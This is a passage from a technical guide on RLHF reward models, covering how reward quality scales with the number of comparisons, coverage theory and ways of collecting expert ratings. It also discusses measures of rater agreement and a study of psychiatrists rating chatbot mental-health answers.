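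They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M), with four choices of f. The table shows some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in gold reward that the curve explains, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

| Reward model and test | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
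| 1.7 billion, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gold reward clearly does not grow in proportion to M or √M. The evidence that √(log M) fits better than log M is weaker. On the smallest model the two fit almost equally well, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. With exact labels, √(log M) fits the larger models better by a small but statistically significant amount. All four curves rise without limit, and the researchers did not try one that levels off, so the results cannot show whether the gain eventually stops.

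The fit also suggests that a modern reward model can learn something below the 2,000-comparison threshold. The smallest model's curve is based on ten datasets evenly spaced in √(log M), about three of which have close to 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If the reward had been flat over those three and then risen steadily, the R² would have been about 0.96 instead of 0.992.

#### What the experiments leave out

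A model produced every label. In the noisy version, the researchers flipped labels at random, more often when the two answers were close in quality. This changed about a third of the labels, but the errors had no pattern. Human judges who all favour long answers keep making the same mistake, and collecting more data from them does not cancel it out.

The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset had 600 comparisons on two prompts and the largest covered 1,000 prompts. People who collect human comparisons usually spread them over many more prompts. At 5,000 comparisons, the experiment had about 17 prompts, while a team asking for one comparison per prompt would have 5,000. The law may therefore be of little use for a collection of that kind. The number of training updates also grew with the data, from one for the smallest dataset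 to 500 for the largest, so some of the early improvement may come from longer training.

The researchers could see the gold reward and use it to pick the best N for each reward model. A real team has to pay people to judge answers to find the best N, and will often miss it. The researchers also did not train a policy by reinforcement learning in these tests. They used tilting, which only reweights answers that the starting model had already written.

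#### What ten times as much data adds

With natural logarithms, √(ln M) is 2.76 at 2,000 comparisons, 3.15 at 20,000 and 3.49 at 200,000. It rises by about 14% over the first tenfold increase in comparisons and about 11% over the second.

These percentages apply only to the term. The fitted curve for the reward also includes a constant, a, and if a is negative, the reward grows by a larger percentage. The ratio between the gains from the two steps does not depend on a. The term rises by 0.39 in the first step and 0.35 in the second, so the second step adds about 89% as much reward as the first. But the second step takes 180,000 new comparisons, compared with 18,000 for the first, so each of its comparisons adds about an eleventh as much reward.

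### Optimizing against a reward model with little data

In the theory, the KL divergence a policy can usefully reach grows with ln(pM). Stopping below that level misses some of the possible gain, and going above it risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons raise the level by ln 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-N, whose KL divergence is roughly ln N − 1 when N is large, that increase supports an N about ten times as large.

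The formula gives no absolute limit, because nobody can measure p for a real set of prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 7.6 if every answer is relevant to every prompt and 3.0 if only 1% of answers are relevant to a given prompt. A team can find a starting point with a small trial. Suppose a reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons does best at N = 16, and people like its choices less at N = 64. With 20,000 comparisons, the theory suggests trying values of N up to about 160.

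A limit found with best-of-N does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach the same improvement and to start overoptimizing. Policy size made less difference, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. A team may therefore be able to run its trial on a smaller policy, though two sizes are weak evidence.

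Having few comparisons is more a reason to stop optimizing early than a reason not to start. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, 2,000 comparisons would support 88% of the gain that 20,000 do. But the team would get that gain only by stopping near the point where it peaks.

Collecting comparisons in rounds may also help. Gao and colleagues extended their formula for reinforcement learning to a team that trains a new reward model on fresh data k times and moves the policy the same distance each time. If d is the total distance, measured as the sum of the square roots of the KL divergences, the final gold reward is βd ln k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. They assumed that every round's reward model is equally good, which is doubtful if a fixed budget has to cover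 all the rounds. Splitting the data may do little harm, though. A team that divides 20,000 comparisons into four batches trains its first reward model on 5,000, for which √(ln M) is only 7% lower than for the full set.

### Why coverage matters as much as quantity

The number of comparisons means little without knowing which answers they cover. A theoretical result from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, makes this precise for a simple kind of reward model. Each answer has d fixed features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. This is like freezing a language model and training only the final layer that turns its internal numbers into a score. With n comparisons, the error in the learned weights is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than:

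C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here C is a constant that depends on the range of possible rewards. The error is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and a reward with twice as many features needs twice as many comparisons for the same error. If d is 4,096, a typical width for a model with 8 billion parameters, √(d/n) is 0.45 for 20,000 comparisons and 0.23 for 80,000. Only the ratio of these two values is useful, since C is unknown in practice. For rankings, n is the number of ranked sets, not the number of pairs in them.

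The formula also measures error only on the kinds of difference that the judges saw. The quality of the resulting policy also depends on coverage, which is how much information the comparisons give about what sets the best answers apart. The policy falls short of the best one by roughly √(d/n) times a factor that grows as coverage gets worse. Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can do better than this in general. If poor coverage triples the factor, a team needs nine times as many comparisons to make up for it.

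#### An example with four answers

Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which more data never helps. They give only numbers, but suppose one feature is a made-up source, which lowers an answer's true reward by 1, and the other is an extra example, which raises it by 0.1.

| Answer | Made-up source | Extra example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
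| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

D is the best answer. The team compares B with C once and A with B in every other comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge wrongly prefers B to C with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. When that happens, the reward model learns to reward made-up sources, and the policy chooses A.

Another million comparisons of A with B would only measure the value of the extra example more precisely, and the team would still end up with the wrong policy 27% of the time. If the team instead compared B with C 25 times, the chance that most of those choices were wrong would be under 1%.

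A cautious method can also help when the data are already fixed. Zhu and colleagues propose marking down any answer whose score depends on features that the judges seldom compared. In the example, the scores of A and B depend on the value of a made-up source, which is estimated from a single comparison. D's advantage over C depends only on the value of the extra example, so the cautious method finds D once there are enough comparisons. This method is hard to carry out exactly for large neural networks, and Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a practical substitute.

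#### Thin coverage in real datasets

A large dataset can still have very few comparisons on a particular topic. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons, including 8,857 on programming, but only 1% of the programming comparisons, or about 90, involve Bash, a language for writing system commands. Of its 8,063 comparisons in languages other than English, about 170 are in Indonesian. A team that cares about Bash or Indonesian can tell almost nothing from the total about whether it has enough.

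Comparisons of older models' answers can have the same weakness. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. In the four-answer example, the judges may have compared A with B many times, while a newer policy chooses between C and D.

#### How far the theory applies to neural networks

Reward models used in practice are neural networks that learn their own features, so the √(d/n) result does not apply directly. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that when Zhu and colleagues extended their analysis to such models, their error bound stayed above zero even with unlimited data. The paper's own bound shrinks to zero at the same √(d/n) rate if the comparisons are varied enough to determine every parameter.

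A language model cannot meet this condition in practice. Each comparison can determine at most one independent combination of parameters, so a network with 600 million trainable parameters would need at least 600 million comparisons. Reward models work with far fewer because they have already learned most of what they need in pretraining. The bounds therefore help show what raises or lowers the need for data, but they can't be used to calculate how many comparisons a reward model needs.

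The two theories also seem to differ on how fast more data helps. Under √(d/n), ten times as many comparisons cut the error by about two thirds, while under the square-root-of-log law they raise the reward only slightly. Zhu and colleagues assume that all answers share the same few features, so every comparison helps the reward model score answers that nobody has judged. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about any other answer. If features are shared, the policy approaches the best possible reward and further data can add little. If rewards are independent, a better answer always exists, but each improvement takes far more comparisons than the last. Real tasks lie somewhere in between, and under both assumptions later comparisons add less than earlier ones.

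Running more reinforcement learning does not by itself require more human judgements. Wang, Liu and Jin prove this in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* for a method that keeps every reward function consistent with the judgements so far. To score a new answer, the method checks whether these functions roughly agree. If they do, it uses their score, and if they don't, it asks people to compare the answer with a fixed reference answer. The number of comparisons grows with the complexity of the reward function, not with the number of training trials. Nobody can list every plausible reward function for a large neural network, but the result supports basing the number of comparisons on the variety of the task.

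### Measuring the learning curve in one's own project

There is no general rule for how many comparisons a reward model needs, so a team should measure how its own model improves with more data. The basic method is to train on a quarter of the comparisons, then half, then all of them, and plot the results.

1. Set aside the test pairs before anything else, and use the same ones throughout, with enough of them to detect the gain that matters. The team should record the loss as well as the accuracy, because the loss also reflects how confident the reward model was. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs stand up equally well to optimization, whatever their size and the amount of data behind them.
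2. Choose the smaller sets so that they resemble an earlier stage of the same collection. If more data will mean more prompts, the team should leave out whole prompts. If it will mean more judges, it should leave out whole judges. *ResponseRank* (2025) does the latter with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs labelled by 227 people. Picking comparisons at random would have left some judges with only one or two, which no real collection would look like, so its smaller training sets add one judge's comparisons after another until they reach the target size.
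3. Train the same starting model on each set with the same settings. Repeat the quarter and the half with different random selections, since one lucky selection can bend the curve.
4. As a check, go through the quarter set four times, which takes as many updates as one pass over the full set. If the result is as good as with the full set, the team needs longer training and not more comparisons.
5. Plot the results against log M. On this scale a quarter, a half and the whole are evenly spaced, because each has twice as many comparisons as the last.

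Suppose a team has 8,000 comparisons for training. Its reward model gets 64.0% of the test pairs right when trained on 2,000 comparisons, 66.5% with 4,000 and 68.5% with all 8,000. The first doubling added 2.5 points and the second added 2.0. If the next doubling adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points, accuracy will reach about 70% with 16,000 comparisons. At three minutes each, the 8,000 new comparisons would take 400 hours to judge. The doubling after that would take 800 hours and probably add no more points than the one before it.

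Three points on the curve are too few for a precise forecast. If the team tests on 2,000 pairs and two of its reward models disagree on 15% of them, a difference in accuracy of 2.0 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.7. The team can tell that the curve is still rising, but not whether it has begun to flatten. The curve can also look flat because the whole dataset is too small. If a team has only 1,500 comparisons and all three reward models are near chance, the dataset may be below a threshold like the one Gao and colleagues found, and the team should collect a few thousand comparisons before drawing any conclusion.

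What a flat curve means depends on how close it is to the ceiling set by label noise. If a perfect reward model would score 75% on the test labels and the team's model has levelled off at 74%, more comparisons of the same kind can add almost nothing. If it has levelled off at 65%, something other than the amount of data is holding it back, perhaps a starting model that is too small or judges who follow different standards. A larger starting model is usually easiest to try because it needs no new labels.

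Accuracy on one topic can also keep improving while the average stays flat, so the team should draw a separate curve for each important topic, as far as the test set allows. To decide where the next labels should go, it can collect two small batches, such as 500 comparisons on familiar prompts and 500 on a neglected topic, and add each separately to the existing data. If only the second batch helps, the team needs broader coverage.

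Before ordering a large batch of comparisons, the team should check that a more accurate reward model picks better answers. The team can have the policy write 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts. Two reward models, one trained on half the data and one on all of it, then each pick the best of the same N answers, for several values of N up to 64. People compare the picks without knowing which model made them. If the model trained on all the data picks better answers, and its picks keep improving up to a larger N, more comparisons are still worth buying. If people find the two models' picks equally good at every N, doubling the data again is unlikely to produce a better policy.

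## Collecting expert ratings and dealing with disagreement

Extra labels improve a reward model only if the people giving them can tell a good answer from a bad one. For medical advice, legal drafting or advanced mathematics, that usually takes trained experts, and experts often disagree. A team should find out how much its experts disagree, and about what, before it pays for thousands of ratings. Teams usually decide whether the task needs experts, recruit and screen them, write a rubric, run a calibration round, measure agreement and revise the rubric before they begin the main collection.

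### From recruitment to calibration

A task needs experts when other readers would miss the mistakes that matter. Non-experts may not notice a wrong dose, but they can see whether an answer is polite or follows a requested format. If only some of the questions need an expert, the team can leave the rest to other raters. It can also test whether experts are needed by having both groups judge the same pairs. MultiPref, the dataset used in *ResponseRank*, allows this comparison. The paper describes four labels for every pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

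Credentials don't show whether someone can apply a rubric. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians through the freelance site Upwork to judge answers to patients' questions. They chose candidates by credentials and recent jobs, then ran two pilots in which physicians had to give reasons when they disagreed widely with the others. Asking for reasons is safer than dropping the outliers, because a team that keeps only candidates who agree will get high agreement from a narrow range of opinion.

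The rubric defines what the experts judge. The team must decide whether experts give one overall rating or rate several factors, whether they rate whole answers or single sentences, and how long the scale is. Each point on the scale needs a description and preferably an example. More points don't always give more information. Bologna and colleagues collected whole-answer ratings on a five-point scale but merged them into three points for the analysis, because the distinction between "agree" and "partially agree" added inconsistency and no useful information.

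Experts also need the option to decline to rate an answer, because otherwise they have to guess when it lies outside their expertise. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) gave ten physicians this option in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. The median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest.

In a calibration round, the experts rate some practice answers alone and then discuss where they differed. The session in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) took 90 minutes. Too little discussion leaves misunderstandings unresolved, but Jafari and colleagues warn that too much may lead experts to adopt a group view, so that their labels measure conformity. The team should therefore measure agreement afterwards, on new answers that the experts rate alone.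 It should also have the experts rate some answers twice, since experts who contradict their own earlier ratings will not agree reliably with anyone else. Bologna and colleagues repeated six answers, too few for a firm result.

The team then sorts the disagreements by cause. If experts read the rubric differently, the team rewrites it. If they imagined different patients, the team adds context to the prompt. If they hold different standards, somebody has to decide which standard applies. A second round of ratings on new answers shows whether the changes worked.

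During the main collection, a shared set of items lets the team keep checking how well the raters agree. Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians rate 200 of their 3,800 questions. Two physicians rated each remaining question, and the tenth reviewed the answers they left unresolved and settled 92% of them.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is how often two raters give the same label, but this can be high by chance. Suppose two doctors each mark 90 of 100 answers safe and 10 unsafe. They agree on 84 of the safe answers and 4 of the unsafe ones, or 88% in total. Two people who marked 90% of answers safe at random would already agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the doctors cover:

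kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

The low value makes sense because the doctors agree on only 4 of the 16 answers that at least one of them called unsafe. The same effect appears in real data. The physicians in the German study agreed on 89% of the answers from a weak language model and 80% of those from a stronger one, but the kappas were almost equal, at 0.62 and 0.59. Most of the weak model's answers were wrong, which made chance agreement more likely.

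Other versions of kappa define chance differently. Randolph's kappa assumes that random raters would use every category equally often, so chance agreement is 50% with two categories. The two doctors have a Randolph's kappa of 0.76. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which kappa each one used.

For ratings on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

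ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Here is an example in which the second rater always gives two points less than the first.

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The averages for the four answers have a variance of 0.33. The two raters' own averages, 4.5 and 2.5, have a variance of 2, and no other variation remains. The ICC is therefore 0.33 / 2.33, or 0.14.

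Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, the observed disagreement is 4, the squared difference between the two ratings of each answer. The expected disagreement is 2.86, the average squared difference across all pairs of the eight ratings in the table. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2.86, or −0.40.

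Alpha can be negative even when raters rank the answers in the same order. These two would pick the same winner in every comparison, so the constant gap between their ratings wouldn't affect a reward model trained on comparisons. A second version of the ICC ignores such gaps and would give them a perfect 1. It suits a team that will turn ratings into comparisons, while the stricter version suits a team that will use the numbers themselves, for example to block every answer rated below 3.

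By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good and anything higher excellent. An alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. These limits are only a guide, because the ICC also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If they are all about equally good, even small disagreements between raters produce a low ICC.

Averaging several raters gives a more reliable rating. If one rater has a reliability of R, the average of k raters has:

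kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If R = 0.2, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43, and the average of nine has 1.8 / 2.6, or 0.69. An R this low is realistic. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had members of the public rate chatbots' written answers from 1 to 100. One rater had a reliability of 0.24, and the average of about nine had 0.74.

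### The psychiatrist study

Jafari and colleagues tested whether trained experts with a shared rubric give consistent labels. They wrote 90 prompts covering ten kinds of risk, such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and substance use, at three levels of severity and three levels of directness. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every prompt, producing 360 answers. After a calibration session, three psychiatrists rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote it.

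| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
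| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

By the usual convention, a single psychiatrist's ratings had poor reliability on every factor, and the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings had fair reliability at best. With the factors pooled, real differences between the answers explained about 27% of the variation in ratings.

To see where the psychiatrists differed most, the researchers measured how far the three ratings of each answer were from their average. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5, for example, have a mean distance of 0.44 points, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 have a mean distance of 0.67. The mean distance was 0.60 for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The abstract calls suicide and self-harm the areas of greatest disagreement, though answers about hallucinations had a slightly higher mean distance than either. The gap between suicide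 and ADHD was statistically significant but not large.

Much of the disagreement followed a pattern. Rater A gave a higher score than Rater C 52% of the time and a lower one only 15% of the time. On the boundaries factor, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 96% of those that Rater A gave a 4.

Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes showed that these patterns came from different clinical approaches. Rater A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and was lenient with those that could not. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Rater C put cultural context first. On boundaries, Rater C gave high marks only to answers that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, since an AI cannot know how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to. Rater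 A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not present itself as therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, and that more calibration would not remove it and averaging would only hide it. The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists held different standards, but weaker evidence that nobody could have reconciled the ratings.

The boundaries scale was ambiguous. A 2 meant that an answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 meant that it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. An answer with no disclaimer that recommends a doctor and does not overstep fits neither description, so both scores are defensible. Asking about the disclaimer and the recommendation separately might have removed much of the disagreement, and the developer could then have decided how much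 each should count. The study did not test this, since it had one calibration session and did not revise the rubric.

It is similarly unclear which direction the harm scales run. In the published rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, but the analysis treats high scores as more harm. Rater C averaged 4.7 for severity and 4.8 for likelihood. By the rubric, Rater C found the answers safer than the other two raters did, but the paper describes these scores as the harshest of the three and as evidence of a consistent outlook.

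The panel was also small, with three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Their ratings can show that such disagreement exists, but not how common each view is in the profession. Each psychiatrist rated each answer once, so the data cannot separate differences between people from one person's inconsistency. The researchers call the result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

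The psychiatrists saw only a prompt and a single answer, with no patient history. Rater B said this meant imagining the person, and that a colleague might imagine someone else. More context might have reduced the disagreement, but probably wouldn't have eliminated it. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which agreement between clinicians assessing the same patients ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder.

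Agreement also depended on which model wrote the answers. On boundaries, the mean distance was 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4. A team that measures agreement on one model's answers should measure it again after the policy changes.

### Where experts agreed better

Other studies also used short texts without a patient history but found much higher agreement. In the German study, physicians marked answers to exam-style questions correct or incorrect, with a reference answer on the screen. Without a calibration session, they agreed 84% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. When the same physicians rated the questions easy, medium or hard, alpha was only 0.21. Since the raters were the same, the difference must come from what they were judging.

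Bologna and colleagues had three physicians rate each answer, either as a whole or one sentence at a time. The physicians agreed more about correctness when rating by sentence but less about relevance, probably because a reader can check a claim on its own but needs the whole answer to judge whether it addresses the question. Rating by sentence also took almost twice as long, 460 seconds per answer instead of 239. Rating only three sentences per answer saved much of that time, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from rating six.

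In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three communication experts to judge 200 supportive conversations on 21 qualities. The experts agreed well when they could judge a quality from the wording alone, such as whether a reply gave practical advice. They agreed much less on whether a reply showed understanding of the other person's feelings.

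| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether an answer is correct, given a reference answer | Cohen's kappa 0.61 |
| Philipp and colleagues | How hard the question is | Alpha 0.21 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Correctness | Randolph's kappa 0.74 for whole answers, about 0.9 by sentence |
| Bologna and colleagues | Relevance | Randolph's kappa 0.71 for whole answers, about 0.3 by sentence |
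| Bologna and colleagues | Whether the answer mentions risks | Randolph's kappa 0.24 for whole answers, 0.27 to 0.43 by sentence |
| Kumar and colleagues | Practical advice | Weighted kappa 0.77 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Understanding of the person's feelings | Weighted kappa 0.29 |

The studies measure agreement differently, and Randolph's kappa tends to give high values, so small differences between studies mean little. Within each study, though, agreement was high on questions about facts or visible wording and low on questions that required raters to guess at intentions or notice what was missing. Scales with two or three categories also leave less room for disagreement than the psychiatrists' five-point scale.

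A team can therefore raise agreement by narrowing the question, but the narrower question may no longer cover what the team cares about. For example, physicians can agree that an answer matches the textbook while disagreeing about whether it would help a frightened patient.

### What averaging does to a reward model

If raters share a standard and make random errors, averaging their ratings works. The errors don't favour either kind of answer in the long run, so the reward model still learns which kind is better, although the gap between the two kinds' scores comes out too small. More labels make the result more accurate.

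Suppose raters have different standards, and 60% want every answer about mental health to include a reminder that it comes from an AI, while 40% find the reminder cold. Under the Bradley-Terry model, answers with the reminder score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than otherwise identical answers without it. Collecting more labels from the same raters only makes the estimate of this difference more precise.

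Training then amplifies this small gap. With the KL penalty of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of including the reminder by exp(0.41/0.05), or more than 3,000. If the starting model included it half the time, the trained policy would almost always include it, even though 40% of raters disliked it.

A reward model trained only on pooled labels cannot distinguish this case from one in which everybody wants the reminder and 40% of the labels are mistakes. Separating the labels by rater reveals the difference, because each rater's choices go both ways if the errors are random, while the same people take the same side every time if their standards differ.

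Averaging ratings loses information in a similar way. An answer that one psychiatrist rates 5 and another rates 1 gets the same average as an answer that both rate 3. A reward model trained on the averages therefore has the same target for both answers, even though the psychiatrists disagreed about the first and agreed that the second was mediocre.

Assigning raters by topic makes the problem worse. If a strict expert rates all the answers about suicide and a lenient one rates all the answers about anxiety, the reward model learns their difference in strictness as a difference between the topics. Assigning prompts to raters at random prevents this. Subtracting each rater's average score also helps if one rater is consistently stricter. It would not have helped with Rater C's boundary ratings, because a rater who gives 92% of answers the same score provides little information about which are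 better.

### Alternatives to averaging

The cheapest precaution is to store every label with an anonymous code for the rater. If a team stores only the average, it cannot recover the individual labels later. Collecting several labels for each item costs more. *Who and What?* (2026) supports the practice but acknowledges that research groups with little funding may not be able to afford it.

With the raters' codes, a team can model raters separately. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge, γ, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

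P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1 point higher, a judge with γ = 2 prefers A 88% of the time and a judge with γ = 0.5 only 62% of the time. Fitting γ along with the scores gives careless judges less influence. In simulations with unequal judges, the ordinary formula gave biased scores, and its margins of error became more misleading as the data grew. The judges in the study were language models, but the formula with γ applies equally to people. It assumes that all judges would rank the answers in the same order if they made no mistakes, so it cannot represent disagreements about values.

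Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, do allow for such disputes. Their reward model describes each answer with features that all raters share, and gives each rater separate weights for them. A feature for AI reminders could have a large positive weight for one psychiatrist and a weight near zero for another. To add a new person, the team keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights.

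In some tests, the raters were simulated, and each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties such as length. Given ten comparisons from a new rater, the method predicted about 70% of that rater's choices. Large language models shown the same ten comparisons did no better than chance. When existing reward models replaced the simulated raters, the method matched or beat simpler ones in most cases. The researchers did not test the method on individual people. A developer who trains one policy for everyone still has to decide whose weights to use.

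The remaining option is to settle the policy before collecting labels. For example, the developer might decide, after consulting clinicians, that every answer about suicide must include a crisis number and a notice that it comes from an AI. Raters then check whether each answer complies, and their agreement will be high because the developer has already made the contested decision. The team should therefore record who made that decision and why.

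Jafari and colleagues prefer to keep differences between experts visible. They recommend that experts state their clinical approach before rating, and that the team sort the ratings by approach. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. Jafari and colleagues also suggest treating strong disagreement as a sign that a case needs human review.

How to handle disagreement should depend on its cause. Averaging works well enough when raters make honest mistakes on factual questions. When experts want different things, a single general-purpose policy has to follow some rule, and it is better for the developer to choose that rule openly than to let it depend on which experts happened to be on the panel.

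### More raters or more items

With a fixed budget, more labels per item mean fewer items. Suppose a team can afford 3,000 labels, and each is right 75% of the time. It could label 3,000 pairs of answers once each, or label 1,000 pairs three times each and take the majority, which is right 84% of the time.

A rough measure of the signal in n labelled pairs is n(2q − 1)², where q is the probability that a label is correct. The term 2q − 1 is the expected proportion of correct labels minus the expected proportion of incorrect ones. It is squared because a signal half as strong takes four times as many labels to detect.

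| Plan | Pairs | q | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 3,000 | 0.75 | 750 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 0.84 | 473 |

Single labels are clearly better. Keeping all the votes instead of only the majority raises the second figure to about 518, because the majority label is right 96% of the time when the votes are unanimous and 75% of the time when they are split. Single labels are also better if raters are right 60% or 90% of the time.

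The calculation assumes that new pairs require nothing except the time to judge them. If an expert has to write each prompt, repeated labels become a better use of time than new pairs once preparing a pair takes more than about 1.25 times as long as judging it. The calculation also assumes that raters make independent errors, but a majority vote can't correct a bias that all three raters share, such as favouring long answers.

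Experiments with emotion labels also favour more items. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budget settings, and the difference was statistically significant at 14. Each extra label for the same item helped, but less than the one before. In one dataset, the first extra label reduced forecast error by 0.58 and the second by 0.22.

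Whether many people should label a few items each, or a few people should label many, is a separate question. Barreto and colleagues give a theoretical answer for raters drawn at random from the population that the reward model should serve. With m raters who give n labels each, the gap between the error measured on the training data and the error across the population shrinks roughly in proportion to:

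√(W/(mn) + B/m)

W is how much the error varies within one rater's labels, and B is how much the average error varies between raters. If m raters give n labels each and the total mn is fixed, the W term stays the same and the B term falls as m grows, so the best plan is one label per rater. More labels from the same people can't remove the B term.

For example, if W is 0.2 and B is 0.02, the formula gives 0.045 for 3,000 labels from 10 raters, 0.012 for the same number from 300 raters, and 0.009 from 3,000 raters. Most of the benefit of adding raters comes long before every label has its own rater. The formula also leaves out the cost of recruiting and training raters, which makes it very expensive to have a psychiatrist rate only one answer.

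In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about comparing models with few labels. They simulated tests that compare two models, using social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with a separate group of raters for each batch. Detecting the worse model by its accuracy took 2,500 labels when the simulation kept each batch with its own raters, but only 500 when it ignored these groups. Each group's rating habits add noise, and a small test has too few groups for that noise to average out.

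This shows the drawback of giving each small group its own batch. It doesn't contradict Barreto and colleagues, whose result concerns training and assumes that raters are a random sample. Small budgets also limit what a team can learn about each rater, since one or two labels aren't enough to estimate a person's standards. With a few hundred or a few thousand expert labels, a sensible compromise is to use as many experts as the team can properly train, assign items to them at random, and have all of them rate a small shared set.

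Adding raters doesn't always increase agreement. In simulated image labelling, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) found that agreement rose quickly with the first few raters and levelled off after six to eight. Where two sizeable groups followed different conventions, agreement was lower even with more raters.

### Why test sets need repeated labels

A reward model learns from thousands of labels together, so one wrong label in the training set matters little if the others are mostly correct. But wrong labels in a test set limit how high a model can score, and that limit can't be estimated from a single label per item.

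Repeated labels let the team estimate the ceiling. They also separate the items that experts dispute from those the reward model plainly gets wrong, and only the plain errors call for a better reward model. If the team just wants to know which of two reward models is more accurate, labeling more items once each may still work better, for the same reason as in training. The team can then estimate the ceiling from repeated labels on a random part of the test set.

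Tests of whether a model matches the whole range of opinion, not just the majority, need many more labels per item. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) studied models that predict how people split over whether one sentence follows from another. Three labels per item gave 81% of the improvement in matching the split that 100 labels gave. Predicting which items people would disagree about took around 20 labels per item to get 89% of the improvement.

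*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two models on seven datasets. When the models were compared by the average size of their errors, the minimum number of labels needed to distinguish them ranged from 200 to 10,000, and the best design used 50 or 100 labels per item on six of the seven datasets. At 100 labels per item, 1,000 labels cover only ten items. Ten items may be enough to distinguish two models, but they can't represent a subject as varied as mental health.

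## Using feedback from people who use the system

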